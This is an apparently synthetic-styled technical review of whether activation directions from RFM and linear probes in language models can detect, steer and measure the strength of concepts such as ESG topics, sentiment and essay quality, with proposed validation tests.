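As a different kind of control, Hsu and colleagues projected activations onto a random direction at each layer and trained a classifier on that single number. For Qwen2.5-7B, this averaged 66.4% accuracy over all layers and 11 tasks, compared with 96.1% for RFM directions. At the best layer for each task, though, random directions reached 92.4% and RFM directions 98.9%. The prompts with and without the concept apparently differed so much that even an arbitrary direction could often separate them. High accuracy at one well-chosen layer is therefore weak evidence that a direction is specific to its concept.

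### Shifted data and matched contrasts

Testing a detector on a different kind of text can expose its reliance on cues specific to the training data. For example, Beaglehole and colleagues used HaluEval to test how well detectors trained on questions and answers transfer to general queries. The table shows the accuracy of single-layer detectors on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Source of direction | Questions and answers | General queries |
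|---|---|---|
| RFM | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Linear regression | 92.0% | 78.6% |
| Logistic regression | 92.8% | 71.0% |

The three methods were within about a point of each other on the original task, but 11 points apart on the new one, with their order reversed. Logistic regression did little better than always answering "no", which would be right roughly two thirds of the time. The researchers had not tuned it, so this doesn't show that logistic regression is generally worse at transfer. Still, directions that score similarly on familiar text can perform very differently on a new task.

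Testing a score on shifted data can't rule out that it relies on cues common to both collections. For example, the word "board" accompanies governance in both annual reports and newspapers. A strength score must also mean the same thing in each collection, in addition to being accurate. If a score of 2 corresponds to a 20% share in one collection and a 50% share in another, their average scores can't be meaningfully compared.

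Matched contrasts test a suspected confound directly. Researchers write pairs of texts that differ in one respect and are otherwise as similar as possible. Here are some invented examples for a score that is supposed to measure the share of governance:

| What changes | First text | Second text | Expected change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, with similar keywords | "The board chose an independent auditor." | "The independent auditor chose a board game." | Large fall |
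| Keywords, with similar meaning | "The audit committee can dismiss the auditor." | "Outside directors who check the accounts can replace the firm that examines them." | Little or none |
| Share, with equal length | Ten sentences, two about governance | Ten sentences, six about governance | Rise |
| Length, with equal share | Ten sentences, two about governance | Twenty sentences, four about governance | Little or none |

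Each row separates two explanations that usually go together in natural text. But matched contrasts only test the confounds someone has thought of. The rewritten texts may also be less natural than the originals, so the score may respond to odd phrasing.

### Does it help if the direction can steer the model?

A detector only shows that a direction correlates with a label. Steering intervenes on the activations by adding a multiple $\varepsilon$ of the concept vector $c$. If this moves the output towards the concept, the direction has a causal effect on what the model writes.

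Beaglehole and colleagues compared RFM with linear methods by asking models to restate a Python program while steering them towards JavaScript. GPT-4o rated the results from 1 to 5. RFM did best overall, followed by the other regression methods, while difference in means and principal component analysis did worse. The researchers ran 15 of the programs with the top rating. Fourteen worked and passed at least five test cases, and the last one worked after they removed an extra bracket. The ratings therefore seem to be a decent guide to success. All the methods got similar ratings on translation between human languages.

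They also steered Llama-3.1-8B to change which Newton it wrote about. When they asked what Newton was known for and steered towards the football player Cam Newton, the RFM direction produced an account of his career. The linear regression direction produced a mixture in which Newton discovered the laws of motion and invented the baseball. When they asked about Cam Newton and steered towards Isaac Newton, both methods produced a description of the physicist, though the RFM answer gave the wrong year of birth. These examples suggest that RFM found a more specific direction, but a few selected answers don't show how often it does.

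Davarmanesh and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, using 512 concepts such as moods, places and fields of expertise. They asked five questions per concept and had GPT-4o judge whether the steered answers fitted the concept. The table shows the percentage of questions for which at least one steering strength worked on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Source of direction | Original token choice | Token chosen by attention | Same, with graded labels |
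|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | 49.3 | 78.2 | 94.8 |
| Difference in means | 42.1 | 74.4 | – |
| Principal component analysis | 40.9 | 73.8 | – |
| Logistic regression | 44.6 | 69.7 | – |
| Linear regression | 40.2 | 50.8 | 83.5 |

RFM is ahead in every column, but changes in the training data had larger effects than the choice between most methods. Graded labels raised linear regression's result by 33 points and RFM's by 17. Linear regression with graded labels beat RFM with yes-or-no labels, which supports the idea that yes-or-no labels omit useful information. But on Llama-3.1-70B, graded labels lowered RFM's result from 83.0% to 72.5%, and they did slightly better than yes-or-no labels only with three times as much data.

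Hsu and colleagues found a different ranking. They tested four models on 11 tasks, including writing C++ and translating into Chinese or French. (Two of the tasks concern refusals.) Averaged over the models, the success rates were:

| Steering strength | RFM | Logistic regression | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 66% | 68% | 67% |
| Adapted to each activation | 79% | 76% | 76% |

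Whether RFM directions are the best for steering depends on how the steering strength is set. RFM was not the best method for any of the four models when the strength was fixed. When a small trained component adjusted the strength at every token, RFM was best for three models and tied for first on the fourth.

The same experiment shows that successful steering does not prove that a direction represents a concept. With adaptive strength, random directions achieved 72% on Qwen2.5-7B, more than RFM directions did with a fixed strength (65%). The trained component had learned from examples when and how much to steer, so some of the information about the task was in the strengths rather than the direction.

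Wang and colleagues used gradients instead of steering to examine the model's sensitivity. They measured what fraction of the squared gradient of the model's prediction loss lies along a probe's directions, and compared it with the fraction for a control task. In Pythia-1B, the probe's directions had the larger share, relative to chance, in about 90% of measurements after the first few dozen training steps. So small changes along these directions tend to affect the model's prediction loss. Like steering, this method tests how the model responds to a change, so it doesn't establish that a text's position along a direction measures the concept's strength.

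### Detection and steering can need different directions

Beaglehole and colleagues point out that a direction that detects a concept may not be the right one for producing it. English and Chinese are easy to tell apart because they use different characters, but there is no obvious reason why the direction that separates them should turn an English sentence into its Chinese translation.

In the earlier example with a noisy column and a steady one, the best detector pointed in a different direction from the one in which the concept moved the activations, which matters for steering. Suppose English sentences are spread over two dimensions, with a standard deviation of 10 in the first and 0.1 in the second, and the Chinese translation of every sentence lies exactly $(4,1)$ away from it. The direction $(0,1)$ separates the languages almost perfectly, but steering with it takes us to the wrong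 Chinese sentence. To translate a sentence, we have to add $(4,1)$.

Detection directions steer surprisingly well, and the researchers describe the reason as an open question. A vector's success at steering is therefore some evidence that it relates to the concept, but it can't replace a test of how well the vector measures the concept in text.

This also applies when the response to steering is gradual. As Beaglehole and colleagues increased the steering strength in the Amazon experiment, the average rating in the generated reviews of 100 products rose gradually from negative to positive. They conclude that sentiment lies approximately on a continuum in activation space.

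The experiment varies the projection and observes the output. Measurement goes the other way, from an existing text to its projection. When we add $\varepsilon c$ to an activation, its projection onto $c$ increases by exactly $\varepsilon$, whatever $c$ represents:

$$c \cdot (h + \varepsilon c) = c \cdot h + \varepsilon$$

In natural reviews, the projection also varies with length, product and style. Similarly, turning up a radiator gradually warms a room, but we can't infer the room's temperature from the radiator's setting, because the weather and the windows matter too. To validate the sentiment direction as a measurement, one would have to score new, unsteered reviews and check whether the scores rise with the customers' ratings.

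### Tests for a strength score

Before using a score to measure strength, researchers should define whether they mean share or intensity and then check the following:

1. The score agrees with human ratings of that quantity on new texts, including when the comparison is limited to texts with a "yes" label.
2. In texts with a known share of the concept, the score rises with the share. To compare differences or averages, equal increases in share should also produce roughly equal increases in score.
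3. The score predicts the human ratings better than keyword counts, text length or the classifier's confidence does, and still helps when all three are already in the prediction.
4. Matched contrasts change the score when the quantity changes, and leave it nearly unchanged when only the vocabulary, length or surrounding topic changes.
5. The same text gets nearly the same score with a reworded template, a different random split or a new sample of training texts.
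6. A text keeps its score when other texts enter or leave the collection.
7. The relation between the score and the human ratings stays the same for other companies, years and types of document, without refitting.
8. The score clearly outperforms scores from random directions, and probes trained on control labels do poorly.
9. The score distinguishes the concept from its neighbours, so that adding a passage about employee welfare doesn't raise the score for governance.

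## Do the scores rise with the amount of a concept?

Both methods' scores tend to rise with the share of a text that is about a concept. Hazenoot and colleagues tested this on artificial paragraphs, and the scores of mean-pooled linear probes followed the share most closely. But a method that only detects the topic of each sentence and averages the results should do about as well, so the test doesn't show that the probes recognise degrees of a concept within a sentence. Predicting human ratings is a harder test, and linear probes have done fairly well at predicting human marks for essays. RFM's developers trained it on star ratings but used the result for steering.

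### Paragraphs with a known share

The ESG labels record only whether a sentence is about a topic. To get texts with different amounts of a topic, Hazenoot and colleagues combined sentences from the 1,000 that they had not used for training:

1. They joined $k$ sentences with the label "yes" and $10-k$ with the label "no" into one paragraph.
2. They made 30 such paragraphs for every $k$ from 0 to 10, or 330 per topic.
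3. They inserted each paragraph into the prompt template as if it were a single sentence.
4. They scored it with the probes and RFM vectors that they had trained on single sentences.
5. They computed the Spearman correlation between the scores and $k$.

The probe's score was the log-odds, and RFM's was the average cosine with its top five vectors. The researchers tested two versions of the probe, one with mean pooling and one with the pooling method that classified validation sentences best. The table gives the correlation for all paragraphs, then for mixed paragraphs only (excluding $k=0$ and $k=10$). The topic rows are averages over the four models.

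| Topic | Mean-pooled probe | Best-classifying probe | RFM, mean of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 0.91 / 0.88 | 0.76 / 0.67 | 0.64 / 0.52 |
| Social | 0.87 / 0.82 | 0.83 / 0.77 | 0.74 / 0.67 |
| Governance | 0.84 / 0.77 | 0.69 / 0.60 | 0.74 / 0.65 |
| Lowest of the 12 cases | 0.82 / 0.76 | 0.61 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.15 |
| Highest of the 12 cases | 0.93 / 0.91 | 0.89 / 0.83 | 0.83 / 0.79 |

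The mean-pooled probe beat RFM in all twelve combinations of model and topic, while the best-classifying probe beat RFM in only seven. On governance, RFM beat the best-classifying probe with three of the four models. Results were similar for shorter paragraphs of five sentences, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.90 for the mean-pooled probe, 0.72 to 0.86 for the best-classifying probe and 0.64 to 0.83 for RFM.

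These figures are less certain than the number of paragraphs suggests. The governance paragraphs contain 1,650 governance sentences, but only about 270 are distinct, so each appears about six times. A few sentences with unusual scores can therefore affect many paragraphs.

### What would a mere detector achieve?

Suppose a score ranks paragraphs with no concept sentences lowest and orders all the others at random. Its Spearman correlation with $k$ would be about 0.25 over all paragraphs and zero over the mixed ones. If it also ranked paragraphs made up entirely of concept sentences highest, its overall correlation would rise to about 0.45, but its correlation over the mixed paragraphs would still be zero.

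RFM did little better than this on environmental paragraphs with Gemma-4-31B-it, where the correlations were 0.41 overall and 0.15 for mixed paragraphs. Yet the same score classified single environmental sentences very well, with an AUC of 0.983. All the other correlations for mixed paragraphs, for either method, were at least 0.50, so those scores tended to rise with the amount of the concept even between the extremes.

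RFM scores that were better classifiers were not better at tracking the share. Across the twelve cases, the rank correlation between RFM's AUC on single sentences and its correlation with $k$ was −0.24. With so few cases, that isn't clearly different from zero, but it doesn't support choosing a strength score by its classification results.

The same problem affects the choice of pooling method. With Llama-3.1-8B, last-token and mean pooling both classified 93.8% of environmental test sentences correctly. On paragraphs, the correlation between the scores and $k$ was 0.70 for last-token pooling and 0.90 for mean pooling.

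### Why does mean pooling do so well?

Mean pooling averages the activations of a paragraph's tokens. If the sentences are about equally long and don't affect each other's activations much, this is the same as averaging the activations of the ten sentences. The probe's log-odds are a weighted sum of activations, so the paragraph's score is then the average of its sentences' scores. Let $m_+$ be the average score of sentences about the concept and $m_-$ the average score of the others. The expected score of a paragraph is

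$$\frac{k}{10}\, m_+ + \left(1-\frac{k}{10}\right) m_-$$

This rises in a straight line with $k$ for any probe that gives concept sentences higher scores on average. How closely individual paragraphs follow the line depends on the noise. If $d$ is the gap between $m_+$ and $m_-$ in standard deviations of the sentence scores, the correlation between score and $k$ in paragraphs of ten sentences is

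$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{1+d^2}}$$

We can estimate the gap $d$ from the probes' AUC on single sentences. On environmental sentences, a typical AUC is 0.98, which corresponds to a $d$ of 2.9 and a predicted correlation of 0.95. On governance sentences, a typical AUC is 0.91, which corresponds to a $d$ of 1.9 and a predicted correlation of 0.88. The observed correlations averaged 0.91 for environmental sentences and 0.84 for governance. For paragraphs of five sentences, the same method predicts correlations of 0.91 and 0.82, and the observed correlations ranged from 0.77 to 0.90.

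Averaging sentence-level detection is therefore enough to explain the mean-pooled probe's correlations. Mean pooling is a good way to measure share, but classifying each sentence separately and counting the flagged ones may be even simpler. The governance probe for Llama-3.1-8B found 84 of the 124 governance sentences in the test set and wrongly flagged 22 of the other 376. With those error rates, the number of flagged sentences in a paragraph should correlate with $k$ at about 0.86. The mean-pooled probe on the same model reached 0.83 by scoring whole paragraphs, and the last-token probe reached 0.71.

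Even a count based on TF-IDF, which uses no language model, should reach about 0.83 on governance. These estimates assume that errors are independent and as frequent as in the original dataset, so an experiment could give somewhat different figures. But a user who wants to know what share of a report is about governance should try counting sentences before scoring long passages as a whole.

### Comparing the methods at the last token

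RFM had a harder task than the mean-pooled probe because it read only the last token, whose activation had to summarise all ten sentences. The probe that classified best also used the last token in five cases, so those cases allow a fairer comparison.

| Model and topic | Last-token probe | RFM, mean of five |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B-it, environmental | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, environmental | 0.70 | 0.63 |
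| Qwen-3-8B, environmental | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Qwen-3-14B, environmental | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, governance | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The probe leads in three cases and RFM in two. Without Gemma, the averages are almost equal, at 0.74 for the probe and 0.73 for RFM. So most of RFM's apparent disadvantage in the mixture test may come from pooling.

The Gemma result needs another explanation because it is the only one of the five in which both methods also used the same prompt template. The probe's correlation of 0.80 shows that the last token's activations contained a good deal of linearly available information about the number of environmental sentences. RFM's score reflected little of that information, perhaps because of the directions it uses or because it gives all layers and vectors equal weight.

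The template may matter too. For Gemma, the RFM template was the question "Does the following sentence contain ESG Environmental content?" One environmental sentence is enough for a "yes", so the model doesn't need to represent how many more there are. The template was the same for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-8B. For Qwen-3-14B it was a longer question that contrasted environmental content with social, governance and general content, and the RFM correlation was the highest of the twelve cases, at 0.83. Because the model was also different, we can't attribute the improvement to the template.

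For social topics, RFM's template referred to the amount of social content, and its correlations ranged from 0.69 to 0.81. A simple test of whether this wording helps would be to score the same paragraphs twice with the same model, asking once whether the topic is present and once how much of the text is about it.

These results concern only the share of sentences in a paragraph that are about governance. A sentence that mentions an audit committee in passing adds one to $k$, as does one that sets out the committee's powers in detail. The paragraphs also combine unrelated sentences from different documents, whereas a real paragraph usually stays on one subject. Spearman correlation depends only on order, so it doesn't show whether going from one governance sentence to two raises the score as much as going from eight to nine.

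### RFM scores for single sentences

Hazenoot and colleagues also plotted RFM's scores for the 500 test sentences on each topic. They used the mean of five vectors from Gemma-4-31B-it and rescaled the scores to run from −1 to 1.

| Topic | Median of correct "no" | Median of correct "yes" | Threshold | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | −0.63 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 16 | 14 |
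| Social | −0.61 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 28 | 55 |
| Governance | −0.28 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 59 | 36 |

Environmental and social scores form two clear groups, while governance scores overlap more. We would expect two groups from any good classifier with yes-or-no labels, whether or not it measures degree. The medians exaggerate the separation because they leave out the misclassified sentences. On social topics, for example, the middle half of the misclassified scores runs from −0.28 to 0.52, which falls between the two groups.

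In his thesis, Hazenoot argued that a perfect concept vector would have a threshold of zero, with positive scores for sentences about the concept and negative scores for the rest. He suggested that the thresholds differed from zero because the vectors also carried a general financial signal. The later paper drops this interpretation because stretching the scores puts zero at the midpoint of their range.

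The raw cosines don't have a meaningful zero either, so a sentence's cosine is informative only relative to those of other sentences. For the first governance vector from Llama-3.1-8B, the cosines have a mean of −0.052 and a standard deviation of 0.020. At most 63 of the 500 sentences can therefore have a positive cosine, whatever the shape of the distribution, but 124 are about governance. The average cosine with the first vector is negative for all four models on both environmental and governance sentences.

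Some of RFM's most confident errors seem more sensible than the annotators' labels. Its highest-scoring error for governance describes how a supervisory board checked a man's business ties against the AFEP-MEDEF Code, a French code of corporate governance. The annotators did not label this as governance, but they applied the label to a sentence about how a firm accounts for the assets of an entity it takes over. RFM gave that sentence a stretched score of −0.466.

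These examples are consistent with a score that measures strength, but they come from the ten most extreme of 95 errors. To provide evidence for this, annotators would have to rate how strongly sentences from the whole range of scores express the concept, without seeing the scores or the original labels.

### Star ratings

In the Amazon experiment by Beaglehole and colleagues, RFM learned from graded labels, which were customers' star ratings. In the steering test, the models reviewed an "average" version of each of 100 items that OpenAI's o1 model had listed. The average rating rose gradually with steering strength, and the researchers report that steering could produce moderately positive and negative reviews as well as extreme ones.

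A smooth rise in the average rating would not by itself prove that sentiment is graded. If each item's review jumped from one star to five at a different steering strength, the average over 100 items could still rise smoothly without any moderate reviews. The researchers describe moderate reviews, so this is unlikely to be the full explanation, but individual ratings would be better evidence than the average.

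A steering curve can't replace a test on new, unsteered reviews. The researchers report no correlation or prediction error for such reviews when they present the experiment. They also don't compare RFM with a ridge probe trained on the same star ratings.

The training prompt asked the model to "Give a rating out of 5" for each review, so RFM may have found the direction that encodes the rating the model was about to give. The obvious baseline is therefore the model's own ratings. If they agree with the customers' ratings as well as the projection does, extracting activations adds nothing.

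Researchers had probed for numerical quantities before this experiment. Hazenoot and colleagues cite *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2023) used probes to recover place and time from activations. Coordinates and dates have known values, so they are convenient for testing whether a direction can represent more than a yes-or-no distinction. But they are facts about the things a text mentions. A probe that places Oslo north of Rome has recovered a fact about the two cities, but it hasn't measured how much the text is about geography.

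### Marks for essays

Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Activations as Features*, trained linear probes on graded human judgements and tested them on new kinds of text, using student essays from eight writing assignments. Human raters had given each essay an overall mark, and had also marked many of the essays for traits such as organisation, word choice and sentence fluency.

The researchers put each essay into a template with the assignment and an instruction to evaluate a particular trait. They took the last token's output from every attention head (one of several parallel parts of a self-attention step). Llama-2-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so they trained 1,024 ridge probes for that model. In each round, they trained the probes on essays from seven assignments and tested them on essays from the eighth.

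They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which compares the squared differences between predicted and human marks with those from random pairing:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $D_{\text{observed}}$ is the average squared difference between the predicted and human marks for the same essay, and $D_{\text{random}}$ is the same average when we pair predictions and human marks at random. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

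Kappa is stricter than Spearman correlation because the values have to match as well as the order. For example, if the human marks are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a probe predicts 2, 2, 3 and 3, the average squared difference is 0.5, compared with 1.5 if the marks and predictions were paired at random. Kappa is 0.67, while the Spearman correlation is 0.89.

The table shows the average kappa over the eight assignments for ridge probes and for small neural networks with one hidden layer.

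| Language model | Ridge probe | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.654 | 0.554 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.652 | 0.587 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.631 | 0.500 |

The best earlier scoring system in Chi and colleagues' comparison averaged 0.597. But they chose the attention head that did best on the test essays, which makes the figures too optimistic. There were about a thousand heads to choose from, so some of the best one's lead is probably luck. They acknowledge that, because they chose the head this way, the comparison doesn't establish an advantage over earlier systems.

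The results suggest that a linear probe can learn a graded quantity that partly carries over to new assignments. For Qwen3-8B, agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.52 to 0.72 across assignments. Essay length may explain part of this agreement, because longer essays often get higher marks and the study reports no control for length.

Chi and colleagues interpret the linear probes' better results as evidence that activations represent essay traits linearly. But a neural network with a hidden layer can also represent linear functions, so its worse results may be due to its training or to overfitting on the seven training assignments. With Qwen3-8B, the network came close to the linear probe on overall marks (0.689 against 0.709) but fell far behind on organisation (0.296 against 0.590). RFM also uses a nonlinear predictor, but it ends with a linear direction, so we can't infer from the network's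 results how RFM would do.

The template had a large effect. With Llama-2-7B, removing the instruction to evaluate a trait lowered the average kappa from 0.652 to 0.541. Removing the text of the assignment but keeping the instruction lowered it from 0.652 to 0.576.

### Do different traits have different directions?

A score for organisation should measure something other than general quality. To compare the directions of different traits, Chi and colleagues extended difference in means to graded labels. For every pair of marks, they subtracted the average activation of essays with the lower mark from the average activation of essays with the higher one, and added up the results. With marks from 1 to 5 and average activations $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_5$, this gives

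$$v = -4\mu_1 - 2\mu_2 + 0\mu_3 + 2\mu_4 + 4\mu_5$$

The middle mark has no effect, and the extreme marks have the most. A mark's average has the same influence no matter how few essays received that mark, so a rare top mark can add a lot of noise.

On five of the eight assignments, the directions for different traits had an average cosine similarity above 0.8 in all three models. An essay that scores higher along one trait's direction will therefore usually score higher along the others. The researchers attribute this to human raters, who tend to give high or low marks on several traits together. They may well be right, but a score that agrees with the marks for organisation still doesn't necessarily measure organisation in particular. ESG scores could have a similar problem if reports with more governance content also tend to have more social content.

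### Validation against outcomes

*LLM-Measure*, by Yang, Duan and colleagues (2024), needs no labelled texts. The researchers describe the two extremes of a concept, such as a preference for tight or loose monetary policy. They append each description to every text in a small sample and, for each text, take the difference between the two last-token activations in the last layer of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The first principal component of these differences is the concept vector. To score a new text, they append a neutral description that covers both extremes and project the activation onto the vector.

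The researchers tested whether the scores were related to outcomes that the concepts should affect. The table gives t-statistics, which divide an estimated effect by its standard error. Values above about 2 or below about -2 would be unlikely if there were no effect. "Earlier measure" refers to a fine-tuned classifier for monetary policy, a word list for innovation and a topic model for information overload.

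| Concept and texts | Outcome | Earlier measure | Model's direct answer | Activation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight monetary policy, 62 sets of central bank minutes | Treasury yields | 2.9 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| Innovation, 5,237 earnings calls | Research spending | 3.2 | 11.4 | 10.2 |
| Information overload, 10,000 hotel reviews | Helpfulness of review | −2.6 | 3.1 | −5.7 |

The activation scores had the expected relationship with the outcome in all three studies. The model's direct answers did slightly better on innovation but had the wrong sign for information overload, which should make reviews less helpful. The researchers did not use the outcomes to find the concept vectors, so the vectors can't have overfitted to them.

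High t-statistics partly reflect large samples. The activation score for innovation has a t-statistic of 10.2, but with 5,237 calls this corresponds to a partial correlation of only about 0.14. The partial correlation for information overload is about −0.06. These outcomes depend on many things besides the text, so even a perfect measure might not correlate with them much more strongly.

For the same reason, a stronger relationship with the outcome doesn't prove that a score measures the concept more accurately. Central bank minutes discuss inflation as well as policy. A score that picked up both might predict Treasury yields better than one that measured only the bank's attitude to policy. Human ratings of the minutes could show which score measures that attitude more accurately.

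Yang and colleagues also tested reliability by rewording the definitions. For information overload, the activation scores before and after the rewording correlated at 0.958, compared with 0.539 for the model's direct answers. This higher reliability is an advantage, but it doesn't show that the scores are valid.

### Political position and emotion

Political position seems well suited to a graded score because people often place opinions on a left-right scale. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) cites earlier probing work in which political perspective corresponded to approximately linear directions. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that linear probes detected political concepts accurately, including in data unlike the training data. But accurate detection doesn't establish that a strongly conservative text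 scores higher than a mildly conservative one.

Emotion research measures intensity more explicitly. *Beyond Sentiment Classification* (2026) compared models' ratings with reference scores using the concordance correlation coefficient, which is like ordinary correlation but also falls when the predictions have the wrong average or spread. A prompted Mistral model with 24 billion parameters scored 0.58 to 0.84 across anger, anxiety, fear, sadness, disgust and optimism, while one with 7 billion scored 0.11 to 0.56. RoBERTa classifiers fine-tuned to predict intensity scored from about 0 for anxiety to 0.53 for anger.

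Asking a model for a numerical rating is therefore a strong alternative to an activation score, at least with a capable enough model. If a small model gives poor ratings, that could be a reason to try probes, because its activations may contain information that is missing from its answers.

Studies of emotion in activations don't always test intensity, even when they claim to control it. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) presents EmoVec as a steering method that controls emotional intensity. To choose the layers, the researchers trained logistic regressions on labels for depression in social media posts and users. These classifiers could identify layers with emotional information, but they couldn't learn how intense an emotion was because the labels weren't graded.

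### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies compares RFM with linear probes on texts that people have graded for the strength of a concept. Hazenoot and colleagues describe validation against human grades as an open problem for ESG text.

A test on emotion is already possible. *Explainable Emotion and Mental Health Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates prompted models on a dataset from the SemEval-2025 competition, with texts graded from 0 (absent) to 3 (high intensity) for each of several emotions. One could train RFM and ridge regression on the activations for the same texts.

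Each method should be trained twice, once on the full scale and once on labels that record only whether the emotion is present. The correlation over all texts would also be misleading here. If the four grades were equally common, a method that detected the emotion perfectly but was insensitive to its intensity would still have a Spearman correlation of about 0.58. The correlation among texts with grades 1, 2 and 3 is informative because it would be zero for that method.

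If the methods trained on yes-or-no labels still ranked these texts well, existing ESG labels might be more useful for measuring strength than they seem. If only the versions trained on the full scale ranked them well, someone would have to grade ESG sentences before either method could measure how strongly they express a topic. Both methods should use the same template, tokens and layer weighting, with the model's own rating from 0 to 3 as the baseline.
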